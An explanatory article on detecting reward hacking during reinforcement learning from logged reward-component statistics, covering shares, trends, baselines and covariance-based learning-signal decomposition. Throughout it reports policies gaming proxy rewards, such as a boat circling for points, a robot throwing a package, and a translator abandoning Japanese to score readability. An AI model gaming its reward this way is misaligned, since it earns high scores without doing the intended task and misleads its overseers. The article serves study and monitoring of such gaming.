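# Detecting reward hacking from reward-component statistics during reinforcement learning

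## What are reward components, and what does it mean to hack them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and more recently large language models that write code or solve mathematics problems. A well-known weakness is reward hacking, in which the system raises its score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. Many developers now build the reward from several separately computed components, such as tests passed and correct format, and common training software records each component during training. Keeping these records takes almost no extra resources, so they are an obvious place to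 look for signs of reward hacking.

### The training loop

The policy is the model or agent being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing actions or outputs. It might choose a steering move for each screen of a racing game, or the next piece of text in a language model's answer. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, such as writing a program to fulfill a request. Training repeats a cycle in which the policy produces a batch of rollouts, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm changes the numbers inside the model to make rollouts that scored above expectations more probable and those that scored below less probable. A rollout's advantage is its score minus the expected score, and it determines how strongly the update reinforces or discourages that rollout.

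Algorithms get the expected score from different places. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice for language models, takes it from the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for the open-source training library TRL, the software samples a batch of prompts at each step, generates a set of answers to each, scores every answer and then computes

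Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the answers to that prompt. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.4, so the update discourages the 0.2 answer, encourages the 0.6 answer and leaves the other two alone. Some teams add a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, though the library leaves it out by default. Either way, the update encourages a quality the designers want only if that quality changes rᵢ, and therefore the advantage.

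### Why designers split the reward

Few tasks have one measurable quantity that covers everything the designers care about. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to reflect arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic laws, among other things, many of them hard to measure reliably and in need of careful weighting against one another. Language models raise the same difficulty. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, note that users want accurate answers that are also efficient, safe and coherent, and that developers commonly respond by giving each wish its own reward and adding the results with weights:

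R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ = Σ wₖrₖ

Each rₖ is a reward component, wₖ is its weight, and R is the composite reward the policy trains on. The same formula appears outside chatbot training. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into programs, gives it as the straightforward way to apply GRPO to several components. It also warns that a component whose scores vary widely can dominate the sum, and describes an alternative that normalises each component separately before adding them.

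Code generation shows the practical reasons for splitting a reward into components. The main component is usually a set of unit tests, small checks that run the program and compare its output with the right answer. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes two ways to score these tests. A binary reward gives credit only if the program passes every test, while a pass-rate reward equals the fraction passed, so a program that passes seven tests out of ten scores 0 under the first and 0.7 under the second. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which deals with less common programming languages, uses partial credit because all-or-nothing scores leave the algorithm with little to learn from. It adds a separate score for whether the program compiles and has a sound structure, since failing to compile is a different failure from computing the wrong thing.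 This score has the lower weight, so that a program cannot get a high reward for tidy structure alone.

Other teams add components for qualities that tests miss. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) describes a reward for web-interface code that can combine a compile check, the error count from an automatic style checker, and two ratings from 0 to 10 by a language model acting as a judge. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates both the source code and a screenshot of the page it produces. Another reward in the paper combines the overall outcome with an evaluation of each step, adds 0.2 for perfect format, and subtracts 1.0 for mismatched tags. The reward in *COBALT* (2026) has parts for correctness, improvement on earlier attempts, and format. The format part includes a small bonus for the length of the model's reasoning and for certain keywords in it. A policy can earn this kind of bonus without writing better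 code, so it is worth watching.

Designers choose the weights to reflect their priorities, but training may not follow those priorities. Liu and colleagues found that when one component is much easier to satisfy than the rest, the model often concentrates on it regardless of its weight.

### Proxy reward, true objective and misalignment

A composite reward, however carefully designed, is a proxy reward that stands in for the true objective, which is what its designers actually want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the true objective as something nobody observes directly during training. Developers build the proxy from human ratings, other models' verdicts or automatic checks, and hope that it ranks outputs as they would.

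Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, classified the ways a proxy reward can differ from the true one, using the example of a city that wants short commutes and low emissions. The proxy can contain the right components with the wrong weights, such as too little weight on emissions. It can measure the wrong quantity for the right concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. Or it can measure too small an area, so that congestion moves from the monitored highways to the side streets. In one of their simulations, a policy controlled a car merging onto a highway and was rewarded for average speed. Small models merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving quickly and left the stopped car's passengers stuck. Five of the nine flawed proxies they built led to a fall in the true reward.

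Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective. Many writers prefer the term specification gaming, which is close enough in meaning to use interchangeably. *Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, defines it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the post's examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead.

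Misalignment is a broader claim than reward hacking. It means that a model pursues goals its designers did not intend, including how it would behave elsewhere, whereas reward hacking concerns only what happened under one particular reward. The arm that flipped the block need not have had any aim beyond the behaviour that training reinforced. Wang and colleagues also distinguish the two, and review evidence that learned shortcuts can sometimes grow into broader misalignment such as deception. Pan and colleagues use "misalignment" more loosely for any drop in the true reward, which is only reward hacking in the sense used here.

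### The boat that did not finish the race

The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced.

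It did not. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, meaning extra points that help an agent learn to reach the real goal, and say that these points changed which behaviour was best. In OpenAI's own, slightly different account, the targets supply the score and there is no separate reward for racing. In both accounts, a chart of the score would have made the agent look like a superhuman player. Someone had to watch the boat or record whether it finished the race to see the problem.

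### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they call the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the true objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

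This means that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. For the boat, π could be a policy that finishes the race and π′ the one that circles in the lagoon.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 proxy point and cleaning the other two rooms earns none. The owner would value the two rooms at 2 points and the attic at 1, so the proxy reverses the owner's preference and is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, and ignores only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but leaving out one more thing can make the reward hackable.

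The general case is worse than the three-room house. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies can exist, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected. A language model's policy can vary continuously, so the finite result gives its developers little reassurance.

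The definition's strictness also limits its use. If practically every proxy is hackable, we learn almost nothing about a given training run from knowing that its coding reward is hackable. The 2022 paper concedes that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the label does not show whether the trained policy performs well or badly. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the definition too restrictive and define hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's.

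That test is workable, but it would miss a policy that inflates its score while its real performance doesn't change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a rising proxy and falling independently assessed performance as its warning sign, but notes that this sign doesn't catch every case, because an exploit may be present from the start or may leave the quality of the work unchanged. All these definitions are difficult to apply when monitoring a run because they require a value for the true objective.

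### What the log contains

Training logs do not include one. For each reward function, the TRL library logs the mean and the standard deviation (how widely the values spread). It also logs the weighted total and its spread, the share of samples in groups where every sample received the same score, the average answer length, and a few measures of how varied the policy's outputs are. Swift, another training library, logs the same statistics for each component and for the total.

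A mean judge rating of 0.90 could come from a thousand answers that each score 0.90, or from nine hundred that score 1 and a hundred that score 0. The standard deviation distinguishes these cases, because it is 0 in the first and 0.30 in the second. But it can't show whether the answers the judge rated highly also passed the tests. Checking that requires the scores of individual rollouts. Each reward function returns one score per answer, but these scores are lost unless someone saves them.

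Some teams log a measure of quality alongside the reward, and the two can diverge. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tracked both reward and accuracy. DeepSeek-7B had the highest reward, but a model with 1.5 billion parameters was the most accurate. On a set of science questions, the three models ranked in the same order by reward and by accuracy. The mathematics result compares different models, so it does not show that any of them hacked its reward.

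### A running example

Take a hypothetical coding assistant whose composite reward has three components, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of tests passed has weight 0.6, a judge's rating of the code has weight 0.3, and a check for correct format has weight 0.1. The log gives these averages at an early baseline and at a later point in training:

| Component | Weight | Baseline | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
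| Tests passed | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Judge's rating | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Format | 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| **Composite reward** | | **0.45** | **0.622** |

The baseline composite is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.45, and the later averages give 0.622. The reward has risen by more than a third, so the run looks healthy on a chart of the composite alone. The components are less reassuring, because the test score has barely changed while the judge's rating has nearly doubled.

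Several explanations fit this table, and the numbers alone don't show which is right. The assistant may have learned to write clearer code, which deserves a higher score from the judge but which unit tests don't measure. It may have learned to add confident comments that raise the judge's score without helping the user. The remaining tests may be so hard that any real progress would show up in other scores first. Or someone may have replaced the judge halfway through training with a model that gives higher scores.

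## How are a component's share and trend compared with a baseline?

The coding assistant's log gives an average score for each component, and the easiest way to compare the components is to turn these averages into proportions of the composite reward. A component's reward share is its weighted average divided by the average composite reward:

sₖ = wₖr̄ₖ / R̄

The bar marks an average over a batch or a longer stretch of training. At the baseline, tests contributed 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 to a composite reward of 0.45, a share of 53 percent. Later they contributed 0.252 to a composite reward of 0.622, a share of 41 percent.

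The share of the gain sets aside what the policy already earned at the baseline and divides up only the increase:

gₖ = wₖ(r̄ₖ later − r̄ₖ baseline) / (R̄ later − R̄ baseline)

The assistant's composite reward rose by 0.172. Tests supplied 0.012 of this, the judge's rating 0.120 and format 0.040.

| Component | Weighted average, baseline | Weighted average, later | Share, baseline | Share, later | Share of the gain |
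|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 0.240 | 0.252 | 53% | 41% | 7% |
| Judge's rating | 0.150 | 0.270 | 33% | 43% | 70% |
| Format | 0.060 | 0.100 | 13% | 16% | 23% |

By share of the composite score, the judge's rating has slightly overtaken the tests. The shares of the gain are far more lopsided, because they exclude the 0.45 that the assistant already earned at the baseline. If every component had risen in the same proportion, tests would have supplied 53 percent of the gain. Tests also had the most room to improve. At the baseline, the assistant was 0.55 short of a perfect composite score, and failed tests accounted for 0.36 of that, or about 65 percent.

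A component's share can fall while its score rises. The tests' share dropped from 53 to 41 percent even though the test score went up slightly, so it helps to plot the raw averages next to the shares. Neither proportion shows which component drives the updates, because that depends on how the scores vary among the rollouts being compared.

Both proportions compare only two points in training. The trend, which describes the path between them, is the slope of a straight line fitted to a component's values over a window, such as the last hundred logged values. For language-model training, *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) gives code that fits this line to reward metrics once ten values are available. Each component needs its own history, but this code appends two different reward metrics to one list when a log contains both, which would distort the slope.

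If the assistant's two sets of averages are 400 steps apart and the changes were steady, the judge's rating rose by 0.10 per hundred steps and the test score by 0.005, one-twentieth as fast. The shape of the curve can also help distinguish between possible explanations. If someone replaced the judge with a model that gives higher ratings, the rating should jump at that step and be roughly level before and after it. If the policy learned a habit, such as writing confident comments, the rating would normally rise over many steps.

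Averaging over a longer window smooths out more noise but takes longer to show a change. If the judge's rating jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 at step 1,000, the average over the last 200 steps is only 0.7 at step 1,100.

### Where shares break down

Shares are easy to read when every component is positive, but rewards for robots often subtract penalties for jerky movement or wasted energy. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that uses a language model to write reward code for robots, includes a log of such a reward. The log comes from training a four-legged robot in simulation to balance on a ball. The reward had a term for staying high enough, a term for keeping the robot's feet near the top of the ball, and a penalty for jerky actions.

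| Component | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Share, first | Share, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 12.29 | 222.18 | 64% | 67% |
| Balance | 8.28 | 179.91 | 43% | 55% |
| Smoothness penalty | −1.30 | −72.17 | −7% | −22% |

The shares still add up to 100 percent, but the positive ones alone add up to 107 percent at the first checkpoint and 122 percent at the last. One remedy is to divide each component by the sum of all the components' absolute values. The penalty then makes up 6 percent of that sum at the first checkpoint and 15 percent at the last.

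These values are also sums over a whole attempt, and the average attempt grew from 11 steps to 238 as the robot learned to stay up, so almost any sum would have grown. Per step, the height reward stayed near 1, while the penalty rose from about 0.11 to 0.30. The robot was moving more jerkily as it got better at balancing, which is hard to see in the sums.

Shares are even less reliable when the total is near zero. Suppose the coding assistant's designers add a length penalty that averages −0.44 at the baseline, so that the composite is 0.01. The tests' share is then 0.24 / 0.01, or 2,400 percent. If the penalty changes to −0.43, the share halves to 1,200 percent, although nothing about the tests has changed. The share of the gain has the same weakness when the composite changes very little. If tests lose 0.10 of weighted reward and the judge's rating gains 0.11, their shares of the gain are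 −1,000 and 1,100 percent. This case is important to detect because the composite would look almost flat on a chart while reward shifted from working code to the judge's approval. The weighted changes, −0.10 and +0.11, are much easier to interpret than the shares.

Changing a component's scale changes the shares even when behaviour stays the same. After the first balancing run, the language model in DrEureka doubled the weight on height, changed that term's formula, and raised the weight on smoothness from 0.1 to 0.5. At the first checkpoint of the next run, the height term was 25.01 instead of 12.29 and the smoothness penalty was −6.52 instead of −1.30. Height's share went from 64 to 93 percent, although the robot's task score was 12.42 in both runs. By the last checkpoint, the robot moved more smoothly than at the end of the first run, even though the penalty was 0.89 per step instead of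 0.30. Dividing each penalty by its weight gives a jerkiness of about 1.8 per step in the second run and 3.0 in the first.

Adding a constant has a similar effect. If the coding assistant's format check ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, every answer would receive an extra 0.1. Training would be the same because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, but format's baseline share would rise from 13 to 29 percent. Its share of the gain would not change, which is another reason to prefer that measure.

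Shares computed from a log can be misleading when the logged values differ from the terms in the reward. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the earlier system on which DrEureka builds, includes the log of a pair of simulated hands learning to pour from a kettle into a bucket. The reward code starts from 1 and subtracts each hand's distance from its handle, but the log omits the 1 and lists the distances as positive numbers. Shares computed from this log would therefore treat distance from the kettle as rewarded, when it is penalized. Other rewards can't be divided into shares because they are products, such as DrEureka's final reward for running forward, which multiplies five terms. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but one term is zero whenever a joint passes its limit, and zero has no logarithm.

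### Choosing a baseline

A share or a slope means little until there is something to compare it with. Developers have at least four options.

A designer can specify how reward should be split among components in a healthy run. The commercial tool RewardGuard computes component ratios over a rolling window and compares them with an expected split, such as 70 percent for the task and 30 percent for safety, according to its developer's announcement, *Stop Reward Hacking Before It Breaks Your Model*. The paid version's documentation lists a default window of 200 and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. According to RewardGuard, the free version analyses logs and makes recommendations but does not change training. By default, the paid version also changes the weights automatically. The developer claims "high precision" in the announcement but gives no test results there.

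In the running example, the result of the check depends heavily on the expected split. A designer might naturally enter the weights, 60, 30 and 10 percent. The assistant's later shares of 41, 43 and 16 percent all differ from these by more than a 5-point tolerance, so the check would raise an alarm. But it would also have raised one at the baseline, when tests made up 53 percent and there was nothing yet to detect. Weights and shares match only when all components have the same average score, so a policy that learned to fool the tests, the judge and the format check equally well would match the expected split exactly. A fixed tolerance in percentage points can also miss large relative changes in small components. For example, a safety term with an expected share of 4 percent could vanish without triggering the check.

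Automatic reweighting can also restore the earlier split without changing any answers. Weights of about 0.77, 0.18 and 0.05 would immediately return the assistant's later averages to a 60, 30 and 10 percent split. The new weights may improve later training because they make tests count for more, but the restored split is not evidence of that improvement.

Early training is a more common baseline, since every run has one. Von Csefalvay suggests measuring the length of the model's outputs before reinforcement learning begins and investigating any change of more than 30 percent in the mean or 50 percent in the variance. He offers these figures as working rules and reports no test of them. The 30 percent rule, applied to the coding assistant's averages, would flag the judge's rating (up 80 percent) and format (up 67 percent), but not the tests (up 5 percent).

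This baseline assumes that the policy was not already exploiting the reward at the start, and that a healthy run keeps roughly the same reward composition. The second assumption often fails. In one of the logs in *Eureka*, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible, and its reward was the sum of a speed term and a posture term. The speed term rose from 1.05 to 204.21 while the posture term stayed near 3.27, so the speed term's share rose from 24 to 98 percent. A monitor that compared shares with early training would have flagged this as an extreme case of one component dominating the reward. But the separate task score, which measured forward progress, also rose, from −0.05 to 3.67. The robot was doing what its designers wanted, and the speed term grew so much because the code used the exponential of the speed.

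A clean run is one that people have checked, or one in which a known exploit is unavailable. It gives the most direct comparison because it has its own learning curve, which accounts for components that naturally improve at different times. However, it requires a second training run, and the two runs must otherwise match in every way that matters. Ma and colleagues warn that the same reward can perform very differently when the algorithm's settings change. Blocking an exploit can also alter the measurements. For example, if the coding assistant's judge receives code with all comments removed in the clean run, it may give lower ratings to honest answers that had useful comments. If one run learns faster, comparing the two at the same step will show differences unrelated to hacking, so comparing them at the same test score is probably fairer.

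Repeating the run with other random seeds, which change the starting values and the order of random choices, shows how much shares vary by chance and so helps to identify an unusual run. Suppose the judge's share ends at 42, 43, 44 and 45 percent in four other runs of the coding assistant. The original run's 43 percent is then ordinary, but this doesn't show that the run is healthy, because an easy exploit may turn up in every run. The number of repeats is usually small, and even the Eureka experiments trained only five policies for each final reward.

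### Using the component record to rewrite a reward

Eureka and DrEureka log reward components to use them as feedback. In Eureka, the language model GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each candidate and keeps the one whose policy gets the best task score. It then gives GPT-4 a text summary, called a "reward reflection", that lists the values of every reward component and the task score at intermediate checkpoints, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. GPT-4 uses this summary to write the next 16 candidates, and the cycle runs five times.

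The prompt includes simple rules for reading the record. If success is always near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a component is nearly constant, the model should assume the algorithm cannot optimise it in its present form and consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. If a component is much larger than the others, the model should rescale it to a suitable range. DrEureka uses almost the same rules.

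There is good evidence that the record is useful for this purpose. When Ma and colleagues reduced the feedback to the task score alone, removing the components, the average normalised score on one set of robot tasks fell by 28.6 percent, with larger losses on the more complicated robots. However, the test measured how well the resulting rewards worked, not whether anyone could detect reward hacking from the record. Eureka also has a separate task score for choosing among rewards, which many language-model projects lack.

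The rule about flat components can be wrong. In another Eureka log, a robot hand had to turn an object to a series of target positions. Its only reward component stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 from the second checkpoint onwards, while the average number of consecutive successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. This is probably because each success brings a new target, so the average distance to the target stays about the same however quickly the hand works. GPT-4 did not follow the rule. It judged the component mostly adequate and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

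In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested what a record of reward components leaves out. Their system, RDA, gives the components and recordings of the robot's attempts to a model that can interpret video. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, scores the robot on each one, explains the failures, and revises the reward code. They compared RDA with Eureka, which used the same underlying model and computing budget but received only numerical feedback.

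One task required a humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. Trained with Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target instead. The success measure did not distinguish this from any other delivery. The researchers argue that a system that receives only the numbers cannot tell apart different failures with similar scores.

On four long humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka's scored 0.47, although RDA's success rate was slightly lower. The gap was smaller on twelve shorter tabletop tasks, where RDA scored 0.95 and Eureka 0.87, and Lee and colleagues conclude that coarse statistics are enough for simple manipulation. On two tasks, they also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time. Starting each round from the best earlier policy raised the instruction-following score from 0.31 to 0.35,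 and then adding the analysis of recorded attempts raised it to 0.82.

These figures warrant some caution because another language model, GPT-4.1, rated how well the robots followed instructions, and each task had only three random seeds. RDA also selects its best candidate using a model's visual score, which is similar to the measure used in the final rating, so this selection may explain part of its lead. Still, the video shows the thrown package clearly enough.

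RDA also uses component values, so the experiment does not make them redundant. In one round, the humanoid leaned on the package with its torso instead of using its hands. The model's diagnosis, which cited the video and a hand-contact component of 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40, was that the reward for forward motion was overshadowing the reward for contact. This diagnosis concerns the balance between components, but it relies on the video and the record of a single attempt, which were more useful here than an average over the whole run would have been.

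### How much of the gain came from length?

A shortcut doesn't always have its own reward component. Early work on chatbots often used a single reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and its score had no components to compare. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) noticed that training made answers longer, and found a way to separate the gain in reward that likely came from the extra length from the rest of the gain.

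One study sorted answers from the models before and after training into groups by length, each spanning 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and compared the average reward before and after within each group. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is the gain that length does not explain. For example, suppose that short answers score 0.2 and long ones 0.8 both before and after training, and that the proportion of long answers rises from a quarter to three quarters. The average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.65, even though neither group's average has changed.

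| Training data | Average length before → after (tokens) | Rise in reward | Part not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to open questions) | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 53.4% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because answers from before and after training differed so much in length that few groups contained both kinds. When the researchers kept the policy closer to its starting point, the part not explained by length rose to 15.1 percent, so length was still the main factor. They suggest that the Stack result differed partly because Stack answers were already near the length limit.

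In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting model over the starting model 56 percent of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58 percent for the model trained on the real reward. On RLCD the figures were 64 and 63 percent. A reward that ignored the content of the answers therefore reproduced most of the apparent progress. The judges' preference for longer answers does not fully explain this, since picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text but won only 48 percent of comparisons on WebGPT. The researchers think the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. Longer answers can also be more informative, so a gain explained by length is not necessarily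 reward hacking.

The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and the reward models of the time, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but length remains a concern. Von Csefalvay reports that many practitioners now add a length penalty or adjust rewards for length, and he regards output length as one of the earliest signs of reward hacking. With a length penalty, length is no longer a hidden factor but a logged reward component, although its negative values complicate the use of shares.

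The grouping method would also work for the coding assistant if someone has saved the scores of individual rollouts. Confident comments are one possible cause of the 0.40 rise in the judge's rating. To test this, one could group the answers by number of comments and compare ratings before and after the rise within each group. If little of the rise remains within the groups, the extra comments probably account for it, and a programmer can read a sample to check whether they are useful.

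## Which component is the policy learning from?

At the later checkpoint, every answer from the coding assistant passes the format check. Format therefore contributes 0.1 to an average composite reward of 0.622, or 16 percent, but the policy can no longer learn anything from it. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each answer's score, so the 0.1 that every answer receives for format cancels out, and only the differences between answers to the same prompt remain. A component's share of these differences can be very different from its share of the average reward.

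### The share of the learning signal

These differences can be divided exactly among the components. Variance measures how widely the composite reward spreads across the group, and covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The variance of R is its covariance with itself, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so

Var(R) = Cov(w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, R) = Σ Cov(wₖrₖ, R)

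Dividing each term by the total gives the component's share of the learning signal:

cₖ = Cov(wₖrₖ, R) / Var(R)

These shares add up to 1. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it rescales every component in the group by the same factor, so cₖ is also the component's share of the advantage's variance. The same rule exists in economics. *Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components* (Shorrocks, 1982) proposed principles for dividing total income inequality among sources such as earnings, investments and transfer payments. When variance is the measure of inequality, each source's part is its covariance with total income.

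Suppose the coding assistant writes four answers to one prompt at the later checkpoint, and that the prompt comes with 25 unit tests:

| Answer | Tests passed | Judge's rating | Format | Composite reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.580 | −1.30 |
| B | 11 of 25 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.604 | −0.56 |
| C | 10 of 25 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.640 | +0.56 |
| D | 11 of 25 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.664 | +1.30 |

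The averages match the log: 0.42 for tests, 0.90 for the judge and 0.622 for the composite. After weighting, each test score lies 0.012 from its mean and each judge rating lies 0.03 from its mean, which gives variances of 0.000144 and 0.0009. The two are uncorrelated in this group, so tests supply 14 percent of the learning signal, the judge 86 percent and format none. Tests make up 41 percent of the average reward, the judge 43 percent and format 16 percent. The update discourages answer B and encourages answer C, although B passes more tests.

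A component's share of the signal can also be negative. If A and B had passed 11 tests and C and D only 10, every component would have the same mean and standard deviation as before, but the judge's higher scores would now go to the answers that passed fewer tests. The tests' share would be −67 percent and the judge's 167 percent, and the update would favour worse code. A chart of the components' means and standard deviations would not show this change, so the calculation needs the scores of individual rollouts.

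Those scores must also be kept grouped by prompt. If all answers to an easy prompt pass 90 percent of the tests and all answers to a hard one pass 10 percent, the test scores vary widely across the batch but not within either group, so they provide no learning signal. When no reward component varies within a group, the advantage formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the group has no effect on the reward-driven update.

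The share measures variation in scores, but the policy may not be able to learn from that variation. If a judge rates identical programs differently from one call to the next, the added variance raises the judge's share without teaching the policy anything. When components depend on each other, each one's share also partly reflects the others. In one coding reward, described below, a program must have valid syntax to compile, compile to run, and run to pass its tests. A program with a syntax error therefore loses all four rewards, and each reward covaries with the total partly because of the other three.

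### When one component varies more than the rest

Designers might expect the weights to determine how much each component matters, but the spread of the scores matters just as much. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a theorem about this. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of component i, with any weight included, let σ be that of the composite reward, and let Xᵢ be the sum of the component's covariances with all the others. Then the correlation between the component and the advantage is

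Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

The theorem follows from the definition of the advantage as the composite reward minus a constant, divided by σ. The advantage's covariance with component i is therefore (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / σ. Dividing this by the two standard deviations, σᵢ for the component and 1 for the advantage, gives the correlation. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of rollouts, but the formula also works for a small group if one uses the group's own variances.

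Multiplying this correlation by σᵢ/σ gives the component's share of the learning signal. When the components are uncorrelated, the share is the square of the correlation. For example, if two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98, and the second reward supplies 96 percent of the signal.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the consequences on translation from English into Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, estimated how accurate the translation was, and the other, jReadability, estimated how easy the Japanese was to read. Readability had the larger standard deviation during training. The results for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, were:

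| Model | Accuracy | Readability | How often GPT-4o-mini preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| After GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| After MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised the sum of the two rewards from 1.32 to 1.50 but made the translations worse. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example it answered with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. For translations into Chinese, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7 percent before training to 68.7 percent after GRPO.

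The remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each component separately within the group and then adds the results. If the K components are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K. In the Chinese experiment, this reduced the share of outputs in other languages to 5.6 percent.

The unequal spread was only part of the problem, because the readability scores also had a flaw that the model could exploit. With a large penalty added for text that wasn't Chinese, ordinary GRPO produced such text only 1.2 percent of the time. Its translations beat the original model's in 71.5 percent of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0 percent. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO made Japanese translations more readable without making them less accurate. A component that dominates the signal should therefore be checked for exploits, but its dominance alone doesn't show that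 the policy has found one.

In another experiment, a policy chose among 50 actions, and three rewards measured the value of each action with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. Nearly all the variance came from the noisiest reward, which was the least informative about any single choice. GRPO improved the other two slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

Designers do not always want equal influence, either. The researchers acknowledge that it could be a problem when, for example, safety should matter more than style or one reward is less reliable than another. They also relied on automatic evaluators throughout.

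*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the imbalance with four rollouts and three rewards. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, while the third varies on a much larger scale and is nearly unrelated to them. The total reward has a variance of 15.5520, and the third reward's own variance is 14.1696, or 91.1 percent of that. The third reward also has a covariance of 0.1728 with each of the others. Adding both covariances to its variance brings its share of the learning signal to 93.3 percent, leaving less than 7 percent for the other two rewards.

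CorrGRPO changes only the denominator of the advantage. GRPO divides by the square root of the summed covariances, whereas CorrGRPO divides by the square root of the summed correlations, which do not depend on the scale of the rewards. Within a group, this change multiplies every advantage by the same positive number, so the third reward would still supply 93.3 percent of the signal for that prompt. The new denominator changes how strongly each prompt counts relative to the others in the batch.

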